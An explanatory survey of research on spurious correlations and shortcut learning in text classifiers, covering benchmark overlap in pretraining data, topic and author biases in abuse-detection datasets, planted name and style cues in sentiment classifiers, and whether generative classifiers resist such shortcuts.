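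They trained models from scratch on four collections of web text and tested them on ten multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks. On each benchmark, collections with a lower UCE generally gave higher accuracy. Because the collections also differ in quality and genre, the researchers then varied the overlap within a single collection. They kept the fifth of its documents that best matched the wording of seven benchmarks and trained on the same number of tokens as before. For one collection and model size, average accuracy on those seven rose from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks it went from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between training runs.

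A benchmark score can therefore go up because the training text resembles the benchmark, with little improvement elsewhere. The UCE failed to rank the collections on tests of grammar and arithmetic. A more serious limit for classifiers is that the UCE, like the measures of vocabulary diversity, does not take labels into account. Swapping the two labels throughout a test set turns an accuracy of 95% into 5% but leaves the UCE unchanged.

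## Abuse detectors trained on posts about a few topics

Social media companies use classifiers to find insults, threats and hate speech in users' posts. Training one requires posts labeled as abusive or harmless, but almost all posts are harmless. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 0.1%, annotators would have to read a million random tweets to find a thousand abusive ones. Collectors therefore look where they expect abuse, so the data is often narrow.

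Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, distinguish two ways of collecting abusive posts. In focused sampling, the collector chooses the topics, for instance by searching Twitter for words that often accompany abuse or by taking comments from Facebook pages on heated subjects. In boosted random sampling, the collector adds posts that are likely to be abusive to a random sample, such as comments by people whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Boosted random sampling changes the mix of topics much less than focused sampling does.

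They compared six English datasets, three of each kind. If a dataset had several categories of abuse, they merged them into one. They trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on each dataset and measured its in-distribution macro F1. They also estimated how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning it contained at least one word from a list of abusive words. Implicit abuse uses other means, such as sarcasm or stereotypes.

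| Dataset | Source | Texts | Sampling | Abusive (%) | Explicit share of abuse (%) | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | boosted random | 9.6 | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | boosted random | 14.1 | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Razavi | various | 1,525 | boosted random | 31.9 | 64.7 | 83.3 |
| Warner | various | 3,438 | focused | 14.3 | 51.3 | 71.8 |
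| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | focused | 35.3 | 44.4 | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | focused | 58.1 | 32.7 | 70.4 |

Implicit abuse should be harder to detect because no particular words mark it as abuse. The scores do mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is the Waseem dataset (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which was by far the most used of the six. More than half of its abuse is implicit, yet the classifier scored 80.5 on it.

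### Football commentators and three busy accounts

Waseem and Hovy's search returned many tweets about women in sport, especially about whether women should commentate on football. Many were sexist, and Waseem and Hovy did not add harmless tweets about sport to balance them. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the dataset's words by their PMI with the abusive label. The top ten were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". In the Founta dataset, also made up of tweets, the top ten were almost all swear words and insults.

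The other two focused datasets have similar problems. "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the most predictive words in Warner because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the dataset's 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive texts, although only 14.3% of all its texts are abusive, which gives a z of about 30. In Kumar, ordinary Arabic first names such as Nahid correlate strongly with abuse. Newer classifiers still have trouble with words for groups of people. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes one built on a large language model that tends to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

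Wiegand and colleagues gave a classifier trained on the Waseem data 500 new random tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

They also deleted words from the dataset, then trained and tested the classifier on what was left. Deleting 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse lowered the F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. In a separate run, they deleted the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had used as search terms, and the F1 fell to 76.3. Some of the search terms were associated with a label, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Neither of the lower scores is an estimate of how well the classifier detects abuse in general, because other coincidental words remained in the data. The researchers picked the 25 words from the top 100 by PMI, an arbitrary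 cut-off.

The tweets' authorship is at least as lopsided as their topics. A single account wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99%. Two others wrote 2,268 of the sexist ones. (Wiegand and colleagues report this as more than 70% of the sexist tweets, but their totals imply about 60%.) Together, the three accounts wrote roughly 73% of all the abusive tweets. A classifier can do well on this data by recognising how three people write and what they write about. By the earlier calculation with four sources, these more than 4,000 tweets provide about three independent observations. Two research groups had built systems that took the author's identity as an input, and evaluated them only on this dataset.

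Finally, they tested each classifier on the other five datasets. Averaging their scores by type of sampling gives the following picture:

| Trained on | Same dataset | Other boosted random datasets | Other focused datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted random | 86.3 | 77.0 | 62.4 |
| Focused | 74.2 | 59.2 | 57.8 |

Classifiers trained on the focused datasets learned little that was useful on other datasets. The Waseem classifier's macro F1 fell from 80.5 on its own data to an average of 58.4 on the other five datasets. Guessing at random in proportion to class size has an expected macro F1 of 50. Even on the focused datasets, classifiers trained on boosted random samples did better than those trained on a different focused sample. The large size of Kaggle and Founta doesn't fully explain this, because the classifier trained on Razavi, which has only 1,525 texts, averaged 60.9 on the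 three focused datasets.

The football test is strong evidence that the classifier had learned a shortcut. The comparison between the two sampling methods is weaker evidence because the datasets differ in other ways. The boosted random datasets contain more explicit abuse, and a swear word is a useful cue on any website. The datasets also come from different websites, with different kinds of conversation.

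### Both sampling methods on the same source

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed the difference in source by applying both sampling methods to each of two datasets. One was the Kaggle comments from Wikipedia, and the other was a larger set of 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. To represent boosted random sampling, they drew random samples of 20,000 posts from each dataset. To represent focused sampling, they drew samples of the same size containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They also drew samples from Civil Comments in which every post mentioned "Trump". They trained a support vector machine on single words and short phrases, and tested it on held-out posts from the same sample.

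| Source | Sample | Abusive posts (%) | F1 on abusive posts | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | random | 9.5 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | many heated topics | 6.2 | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | random | 8.1 | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | many heated topics | 9.3 | 28.9 | 62.2 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6 | 38.9 | 66.3 |

(The macro F1 figures follow from their scores for the two classes.)

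The samples on many heated topics had lower scores than the random samples, as in the earlier study. Razo and Kübler call the trend "much less pronounced" and conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method. They put the gap at about 1%, but in macro F1 it is 6.6 points for Wikipedia and 2.7 for Civil Comments. In Wiegand and colleagues' study, the gap between the two groups of datasets is 12 points, so the gaps Razo and Kübler found are about a quarter to half as large.

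However, Razo and Kübler replicated the less important half of the original result. A shortcut does harm when a classifier is used on texts from other sources, but they always trained and tested within the same sample. They list training on one kind of sample and testing on the other as future work. Their focused samples also covered a long list of topics, so they were much less narrow than the Waseem dataset.

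The "Trump" samples are closer to a narrow dataset, and they produced the highest scores of the three Civil Comments conditions. Higher scores would be expected if a narrow topic makes coincidental words more useful within the sample. But these samples also contained the most abuse, which gave the classifier more examples of the rarer class, and Razo and Kübler consider the share of abusive posts the best predictor of the scores. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

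They also measured the share of words in the held-out posts that had not occurred in training. For Wikipedia, it was 4.2% in the random samples and 3.2% in the topic samples. For Civil Comments, it was 2.7% in the random samples, 1.9% in the topic samples and 2.2% for "Trump". Choosing posts by topic therefore made the vocabulary more repetitive, but the size of the effect did not predict how well the classifier performed.

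Razo and Kübler did not confirm Wiegand and colleagues' finding that focused datasets contain less explicit abuse, which was part of the original explanation. Using a list of abusive words that three native speakers had checked, they found that the explicit share was about the same in both Wikipedia samples (64% and 65%), and that in Civil Comments it was higher in the topic samples (39% against 32%). They also found that the longer list behind the earlier figures matched 77% of the harmless posts in a random Wikipedia sample, so the explicit shares in the first table of this section are rough at best.

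### Harmless comments about editing Wikipedia

Boosted random sampling has its own weakness, because the sample still comes from a single website. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, examined about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, about 15,000 of them labelled "toxic". They sorted the comments into 20 topics with a topic model, a program that, without using the labels, groups texts by the words they share. Eleven topics were about running an encyclopedia, with typical words such as "page", "edit", "delete" and "copyright". These topics covered 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

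"Edit" is thus a token coincidence for the harmless class. A classifier can learn that comments about editing are harmless, and training then does less to teach it what makes other comments harmless. The researchers checked this by training BERT only on comments from the eleven topics and testing it on tweets. It caught more of the abusive tweets than classifiers trained on other topics, but it also labeled many ordinary tweets toxic, apparently because they did not resemble discussions of Wikipedia.

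They then took the full dataset and deleted only the harmless comments on those eleven topics. The macro F1 on tweets rose from 0.89 to 0.91, while the score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89. By class, the share of tweets that the classifier labelled correctly changed as follows:

| Tweets | All Wikipedia comments (%) | Without harmless comments on editing topics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 96 |
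| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 67 |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26 | 30 |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35 | 40 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96 | 97 |

The gains are small, but they occur in every row, including the harmless tweets. Deleting harmless comments also changes the balance between the classes, but when the researchers varied only that balance in a separate experiment, accuracy on abusive tweets rose while accuracy on harmless ones fell. Tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments did not change the average accuracies. So neither the class balance nor the amount of text explains why all five rows improved.

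Also deleting the toxic comments on the editing topics gave a macro F1 of 0.90 and lowered accuracy on racist tweets to 32%. But this version needs no labels, so a collector could drop these topics, which make up over half of the dataset, before paying annotators.

The classifier missed 74% of the sexist tweets, even though its original macro F1 of 0.89 on both tweets and Wikipedia suggests that it transfers perfectly. These misses hardly affected the overall score because 72% of the unwelcome tweets in the test were in the "abusive" class, where the classifier did very well.

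### Varying the groups and the generators at a fixed size

The studies described so far compared existing datasets or samples from them. With language models, researchers can instead generate a dataset and vary one thing at a time. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write short monologues in which an invented character expresses positive or negative views about one of 34 identity groups, such as Muslims, women or refugees. They labeled a text "hate" if at least four of six automatic judges classified it as hate.

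To separate diversity from quantity, they drew training sets of equal size that covered different numbers of groups and generators. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, on each set and averaged its F1 over four outside benchmarks. Unfortunately, the figures in the running text of the paper differ from those in its table of results:

| Training texts | Identity groups | Generators | Average F1, text (%) | Average F1, table (%) |
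| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 67.6 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 8 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 1 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

In both the paper's body text and its table, increasing variety while keeping the number of texts fixed helped each time, but the reported gains differ. With 2,000 texts, going from one group and one generator to all of them adds 1.7 points in the body text and 8.1 in the table. The table's figures are probably more reliable because they average five training runs and match the gains that Zhang and colleagues report in their significance tests.

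The evidence for using more generators is better than the evidence for covering more groups. In the table, using eight generators instead of one added 6.3 points with 2,000 texts and 4.0 points with 10,000. The 10.2-point gain that Zhang and colleagues report for groups compares 2,000 texts on one group with 10,000 texts on 34 groups, so it includes the effect of five times as much text. They did not train on 2,000 texts about many groups from a single generator. With 10,000 texts from one generator, going from five groups to 34 added 2.3 points.

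The larger runs don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more text. With all eight generators, the average F1 rose from 74.3% for ten groups to 75.6% for 17 and 77.6% for 34, but the training set also grew from 20,000 to 67,000 texts. The run with ten groups even did worse than the one with five groups and half as many texts. Similarly, a small language model trained on all 67,000 texts scored 79.9% on twelve groups that it had handled badly, against 55.6% when trained on roughly 2,000 texts about the group being tested. That difference could come from variety or from having over thirty times as much text.

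The gains are also uneven across the benchmarks. One collection of tweets, on which F1 rose from 48.5% to 66.9%, accounted for more than half of the 8.1 points that groups and generators together added at the smaller size. On another benchmark, adding groups to the eight generators lowered F1 from 69.6% to 67.8%.

Using several generators may also introduce a new coincidence. The judges called about 4% of the three commercial models' output hateful, against 15% to 19% for the open models. In the full corpus, the commercial models wrote about 23% of the harmless texts but 5% of the hateful ones. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels within each identity group, but do not mention doing so within each generator. A detector could therefore learn to treat a commercial model's style as a sign that a text is harmless. The scores suggest that this did less damage than relying on a single generator,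 though balancing the labels within each generator might have produced a larger gain.

### Differing definitions of abuse

A detector may do badly on another dataset because the people who labelled that dataset meant something else by "abuse". A Wikipedia comment counts as toxic if it is likely to make somebody leave the discussion. Waseem and Hovy looked for racism and sexism, so a tweet that insults someone for another reason can fall under "neither". A detector that had learned the Wikipedia definition perfectly would still make errors on their tweets. Most cross-dataset studies merge the categories into "abusive" and "harmless", which hides such differences without removing them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which merges the labels of sixteen datasets in this way, warns readers to keep these differences in mind when they compare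 scores.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a detector on a set of English tweets. Its macro F1 was 0.795 on that dataset but 0.431 on English posts from a second one. They attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards, but other differences between the datasets may also have contributed. The second dataset's collectors searched for words about identity groups, so its topics differ, and 88% of its posts are offensive, compared with about a third in the first.

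A change in class balance can lower macro F1 considerably even when the definition of an offensive post, the vocabulary and the detector stay the same. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of offensive posts and 80% of harmless posts in any dataset. If a third of the posts are offensive, its macro F1 is 0.78. If 88% are offensive, its macro F1 falls to 0.68, because the detector now mistakes more offensive posts for harmless ones than there are harmless posts in the data.

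*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) found that detectors did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions of hate speech. It broke down the published definitions of six datasets into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count, and measured how much of the hate speech in each dataset a model trained on another one could find. The result suggests that differing definitions are not the main obstacle to transfer, but the evidence is limited because the measure doesn't count false alarms, so models that flag a lot score better.

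They found that models trained on the Waseem data did badly on simple test sentences about race, even though the dataset's definition covers racism in general. The word "black" occurs in only 64 of the roughly 17,000 tweets, and just 11 of those are labelled "racist". A broad definition doesn't help a classifier if the training examples cover little of it. The link between a word and a label can also change within one dataset. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) notes that in HatEval, a set of tweets from a 2019 competition, annotators labelled tweets with certain hashtags hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets.

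The best way around the problem is to keep the definition fixed and vary only the training text. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko did this by deleting comments about editing, and Zhang and colleagues did it by varying groups and generators. In both cases the test labels may not match the training labels, but any mismatch is the same before and after the change, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. The football test avoids the problem differently, because the researchers read the new tweets themselves and found nearly all of them harmless by any definition.

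Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, instead chose datasets with similar guidelines. The posts came from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and were collected without keyword searches. On each platform, BERT models trained on another platform scored 3 to 16 macro F1 points below the model trained on that platform. Words with no obvious connection to hate, such as "people", "country" and "kids", were still among the best predictors of the hateful label. Avoiding keyword searches had therefore not removed the coincidences, though the gaps in score may also reflect differences in slang and in whom the users attack.

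Ramponi and Tonelli tried to fix the models by deleting such words from the training text. This improved seven of the twelve transfers from one platform to another, most by about a point or less. Replacing the words with a placeholder improved five. Hiding words for identity groups, such as "muslim" and "women", had a clearer effect. With those words hidden, the model trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless Stormfront posts that mentioned such groups, down from 40%. But its macro F1 on Stormfront fell from 67.7 to 63.1, because posts on that forum that mention these groups are often hateful.

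## Film-review classifiers and the actor's name

Abuse datasets contain many coincidental words, so it is hard to tell how much harm each one does. Researchers can measure this by planting a single cue in ordinary text and controlling how often it occurs and with which label. A person's name is a realistic cue in film reviews. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of "Spielberg". If most reviews that mention the director are positive, a classifier can learn to treat his name as a sign of a positive review.

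In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) paired actors' names, planting the "Good" actor's name in positive training reviews and the "Bad" actor's name in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to label reviews as positive or negative. The most informative test reviews are those in which the name and sentiment conflict, such as a negative review that mentions the Good actor. The correct label doesn't depend on which actor the review mentions, so if the classifier's answer changes with the name, it is using the shortcut.

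### How many mentions it takes

The training set had about 24,000 reviews. A name that appeared in just 0.1% of them, or about 24 reviews, affected the classifier, though the size of the effect varied between pairs of actors. When the name appeared in 1%, or about 240 reviews, the classifier relied on it almost completely. It correctly labelled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews containing the Good actor's name.

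These counts are small compared with those of the frequent words in earlier sections. If two labels are balanced and a word occurs n times, always with the same label, its z-statistic is √n. For 240 mentions z is 15.5, but for 24 it is 4.9, just under Gardner and colleagues' threshold of 4.96. So a name can start to influence a classifier before a strict statistical test would flag it.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either. If the name occurs in 1% of the held-out reviews, the classifier's use of it changes in-distribution accuracy by at most one percentage point. That change is an improvement, because the name agrees with the label in those reviews.

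### Frequency and purity

Eshuijs and colleagues varied the purity of the name as well as its frequency. Purity is the share of the name's occurrences that fall in one class. Logistic regression, introduced in the first section, is simple enough to show what each quantity does. Suppose a word occurs in n training texts, a share q of them positive, and nothing else in those texts gives any clue to the label. Let p be the probability of "positive" that the classifier currently gives them. Each positive text pushes the word's weight up by 1 − p and each negative text pushes it down by p. The total push is

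nq(1 − p) − n(1 − q)p = n(q − p).

The weight stops changing when p equals q, which happens at a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). Frequency therefore determines how fast the weight grows, and purity determines where it stops:

| Purity | Final weight |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | keeps growing until training ends |

The other words in a real review also contribute, so the exact values will differ, but the formula shows why exceptions are so valuable. Once the classifier gives texts with the name a 99% probability of being positive, another positive text with the name raises the name's weight by only 0.01 times the learning rate, while a negative one lowers it by 0.99 times the learning rate.

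Neural networks can need more exceptions than this suggests before they stop relying on a coincidental pattern. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, had a language model rewrite the film-review sentences of SST in either Generation Z slang or mock Shakespearean English. Slang went mainly with positive sentences, and the share of training sentences that followed the pattern, called purity, ranged from 50% to 90%. For the test, they assigned the styles at random and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and style. At 90% purity, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27%, so exceptions in one in ten training sentences were not nearly enough. However, unlike an actor's name, which appears only occasionally, a style leaves traces in every sentence.

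A word's absence can also act as a cue. When Zhou and colleagues inserted "honestly" at full strength, every five-star review contained it, so a review without the word could not have five stars. They also trained BERT on data with a fifth fewer insertions at every rating. The purity stayed the same because the word was still spread over the ratings in the same proportions, but a fifth of the five-star reviews now lacked it. The word's average contribution to a five-star prediction, measured by SHAP, fell from 1.58 to 0.53.

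In another of their experiments, the shortcut extended to names that weren't in the training reviews. They added a sentence saying where the reviewer was writing, usually naming a country if the rating was high and a city if it was low. The test reviews used different countries and cities, but BERT's macro F1 was 0.65 when the pattern held and 0.32 when it was reversed. BERT had learned during pre-training which names are countries, and fine-tuning linked ratings to the whole category. Deleting the individual names that correlate with a label may therefore not remove the shortcut.

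### From the name to the label

GPT-2 is a transformer that represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when a head updates a token, it can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The head assigns each of these tokens a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes a vector vᵢ from each. Its output is the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, which feeds into the vector of the token being updated.

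Eshuijs and colleagues found that certain heads, which they call Label Heads, focus on the actor's name and push the classifier towards a label before it has processed the whole review. For example, a review might begin with the Good actor's name and continue "is wasted in this dreadful film". The vector at the name cannot contain anything about "wasted" or "dreadful", because those words come later. A head that uses that vector to push the classifier towards "positive" therefore takes no account of what the reviewer wrote about the actor.

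Head-based Token Attribution traces a classifier's verdict back to individual words. An attention head's output is a sum with one term per token, so each token's contribution can be measured separately. If d is the direction that makes a positive answer more likely, token i contributes aᵢ(vᵢ · d) to the head's output in that direction, where aᵢ is the weight the head puts on the token and vᵢ is the token's vector. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on the actor's name, whose vector scores +4 in that direction, and 10% on "dreadful", which scores −3. The name contributes 2.4 and "dreadful" −0.3. If the other tokens are neutral, the total is 2.1 towards "positive", almost entirely because of the name. Someone checking a classifier can look for tokens with high contributions without knowing which name is the problem. They still have to judge whether each token is legitimate evidence, since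 "superb" should score high too.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had responded to the names. This reduced the accuracy drop caused by conflicting names from about 30 points to about 6.

This test is more convincing than the attention weights alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such experiments, warns that heads with easily interpreted attention patterns are often dispensable, and that many heads duplicate one another's work. Duplication might account for the remaining 6 points. The review also notes that such interventions can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

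Fine-tuning seems to change how the model represents the coincidental word itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compared each token's nearest neighbours in BERT-like models before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models represented coincidental words such as "performances", which doesn't make a film review positive, much like genuine sentiment words such as "excellent". This fits the finding about heads, since a head that has learned to collect praise from earlier tokens will also collect it from a name if fine-tuning has made the name resemble praise.

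### Fast shortcuts and slow exceptions

Classifiers learn texts with a coincidental word faster than other texts. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) call a word biased if it occurs at least three times in the training data and at least 80% of its occurrences have the same label. They studied 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, about 41% of which contained a biased word. The task was to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. They trained three models on the pairs with a biased word first, on the other pairs first, or on all pairs in random order. In all three models, the training error fell faster on the pairs with a biased word.

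Their definition is loose, because a word unrelated to the label that occurs exactly three times in this dataset has a 27% chance of getting the same label each time. Many of the biased words must therefore come from chance in sampling rather than from the habits of the people who wrote the questions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives the result some independent theoretical support by proving, for a simple artificial task, that training learns an easy shortcut before the real pattern.

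The order of learning matters because of the shrinking corrections described above. Once the classifier can label a review correctly and confidently from the name alone, that review contributes almost nothing to further training, so the classifier learns little from the words "wasted" and "dreadful" in it. The remaining corrections come mostly from reviews where the name suggests the wrong label. The classifier can learn from these reviews that the name is unreliable, or it can memorise them.

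Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pre-trained models can learn a lot from a few exceptions. They studied word overlap rather than names. In the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the words of its premise usually follows from it. The HANS test set includes many pairs where such a hypothesis does not follow. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. A model that relies on overlap fails on these pairs, so its accuracy on the whole set is close to 50%.

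BERT with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, pre-trained BERT 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa model 77.1%. Pre-training had made the models better at learning from exceptions in the training data, but had not taught them to ignore overlap. Of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 are exceptions in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. The researchers sorted the pairs without entailment by overlap and deleted them, starting with those that had the most overlap. When the deletions reached 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference, so the models had depended on the exceptions.

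Exceptions don't always help this much. Quora Question Pairs, a set of questions labelled as paraphrases or not, contains 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. On a test set of similar pairs, pre-trained BERT scored 36.1%, while a randomly initialised version scored 40.6%. These pairs are longer and grammatically more complicated than those in HANS, which come from a handful of templates. Models trained directly on examples of each kind soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs, even with almost 12,000 examples. An actor's name should be closer to HANS in difficulty, because the exceptions are ordinary reviews and the classifier only has to use sentiment instead.

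The models also need time to learn the exceptions. BERT's in-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on the difficult pairs kept rising until around the tenth. Developers often stop training when the validation score stops improving, which here would have been before the model had learned much from the exceptions.

Another approach is to give easy examples less weight in training. Du and colleagues did this for texts with biased words, depending on how strongly those words were tied to a label. On a Chinese sentiment dataset, this raised BERT's accuracy on a deliberately difficult test set from 65.8% to 67.5% and left its in-distribution accuracy at 95.5%. Two other models gained about one percentage point. One likely reason for these small gains is that 95% of the training texts contained a biased word, so there were few texts without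 one to favour.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-2 and BERT are old and small, but Zhou and colleagues also ran their experiments on three larger models, fine-tuning each on reviews with a planted cue. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost when the test data reversed the pattern.

| Model | "Honestly" in Yelp reviews | "Honestly" in emotion texts | Formal or casual style in Yelp reviews |
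| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (0.1 billion parameters) | 31.0 | 48.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 4.2 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 56.2 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 9.9 | 22.9 | 25.1 |

The larger models usually lost less than BERT, but the losses did not shrink steadily with size. The two versions of Llama 2 rank in opposite order in the first two columns. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may also be better at picking up subtle cues such as style.

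Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, reports a much larger drop in accuracy for a newer model, Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. Singh used capitalisation as the planted cue, putting negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case in a given share of the SST training data and leaving the rest unchanged. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell from 93.2% with no planted cue to 49.0% when 99% of the training sentences carried it. For Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

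Accuracy fell to 49.0% because the usual version of SST is already in lower case, so a classifier that has learned to associate lower case with praise will call nearly every unaltered sentence positive and get about half of them right. Singh also tried putting "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. This reduced accuracy less, and Gemma still scored 84.2% at the 99% level. The unaltered test sentences have no speaker label, but they do have the lower-case cue, which wrongly suggests praise in half of them. The speaker label is more like an actor's name than capitalisation is, but a fair comparison would need test sentences with the wrong speaker.

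Singh attributes the difference to how the models represent the two cues. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Singh trained one probe to detect sentiment and another to detect the cue, then measured how closely their directions aligned. The alignment was high for capitalisation and lower for speaker labels. Penalising this alignment during training raised accuracy on the unaltered sentences from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. With word overlap in MNLI as the cue, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% and from 81.3% to 91.3%, respectively. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which is suspicious, and somebody should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the method.

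Llama started at 69.6% in that comparison, well above its 49.0% in the first experiment, although 99% of the training sentences carried the cue in both. The difference may come from the number of training sentences without the cue. The first experiment seems to have used 2,000 sentences, which leaves about 20 without it, and the comparison used 10,000, which leaves about 100. However, Gemma gained only one point from the larger set, so this number can't be the only factor.

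The largest model in these studies has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The studies show that a model newer than BERT and a hundred times larger can still learn a planted shortcut, but they do not show how the strongest current models would behave after the same fine-tuning.

### Generative classifiers

BERT and the other classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given the text, p(y | x). A generative classifier instead estimates the probability of the text given each label, p(x | y), and combines this with the frequency of the labels using Bayes' rule. With a language model, this means putting each label in turn in front of the text, adding up the log-probabilities of all the words that follow, and choosing the label with the highest total.

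Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers are protected against shortcut learning. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut gives it the right answers, but a generative one has to account for every word, so it must also learn the genuine evidence. They tested this on four image datasets and one text dataset, CivilComments, where the coincidental cues are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary discriminative one.

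The argument may not hold for text. A classifier can learn the genuine evidence and still use the coincidence. The naive Bayes classifier trained on six hotel reviews is generative, yet it learned to rely on "pool". If generative and discriminative classifiers both learned the training distribution perfectly, Bayes' rule would give them identical predictions, including those based on the shortcut, so any advantage must come from how they fail to learn it perfectly.

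The result on CivilComments is also less clear than it looks. The generative classifier's in-distribution accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the discriminative one. Most of the comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more comments as toxic loses overall accuracy but finds more of the toxic comments in the groups where it was weakest. A discriminative classifier trained with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.1% and kept its overall accuracy at 90.1%. Li and colleagues' results for images are much stronger.

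Kasa and colleagues, at Amazon, reached the opposite conclusion. They first compared two small networks, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440, on artificial numbers rather than text. One number reflected the true class, another matched it 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The generative network had the lower worst-group accuracy, and adding more noise brought that accuracy close to chance, presumably because the network has to model the noise as well.

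For text, they compared BERT with GPT-2, which differ in more than the way they classify. In the experiment with slang and Shakespearean English, the generative GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to zero at 90% purity, compared with BERT's 27%. On CivilComments, they trained three sizes of each model from scratch and also used the standard pre-trained versions:

| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (%) | Small | Medium | Large | Pre-trained |
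| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label before the text (generative) | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The small generative model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and its F1 match those of a classifier that calls every comment harmless, so the model had probably learned nothing useful. Its result of zero is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

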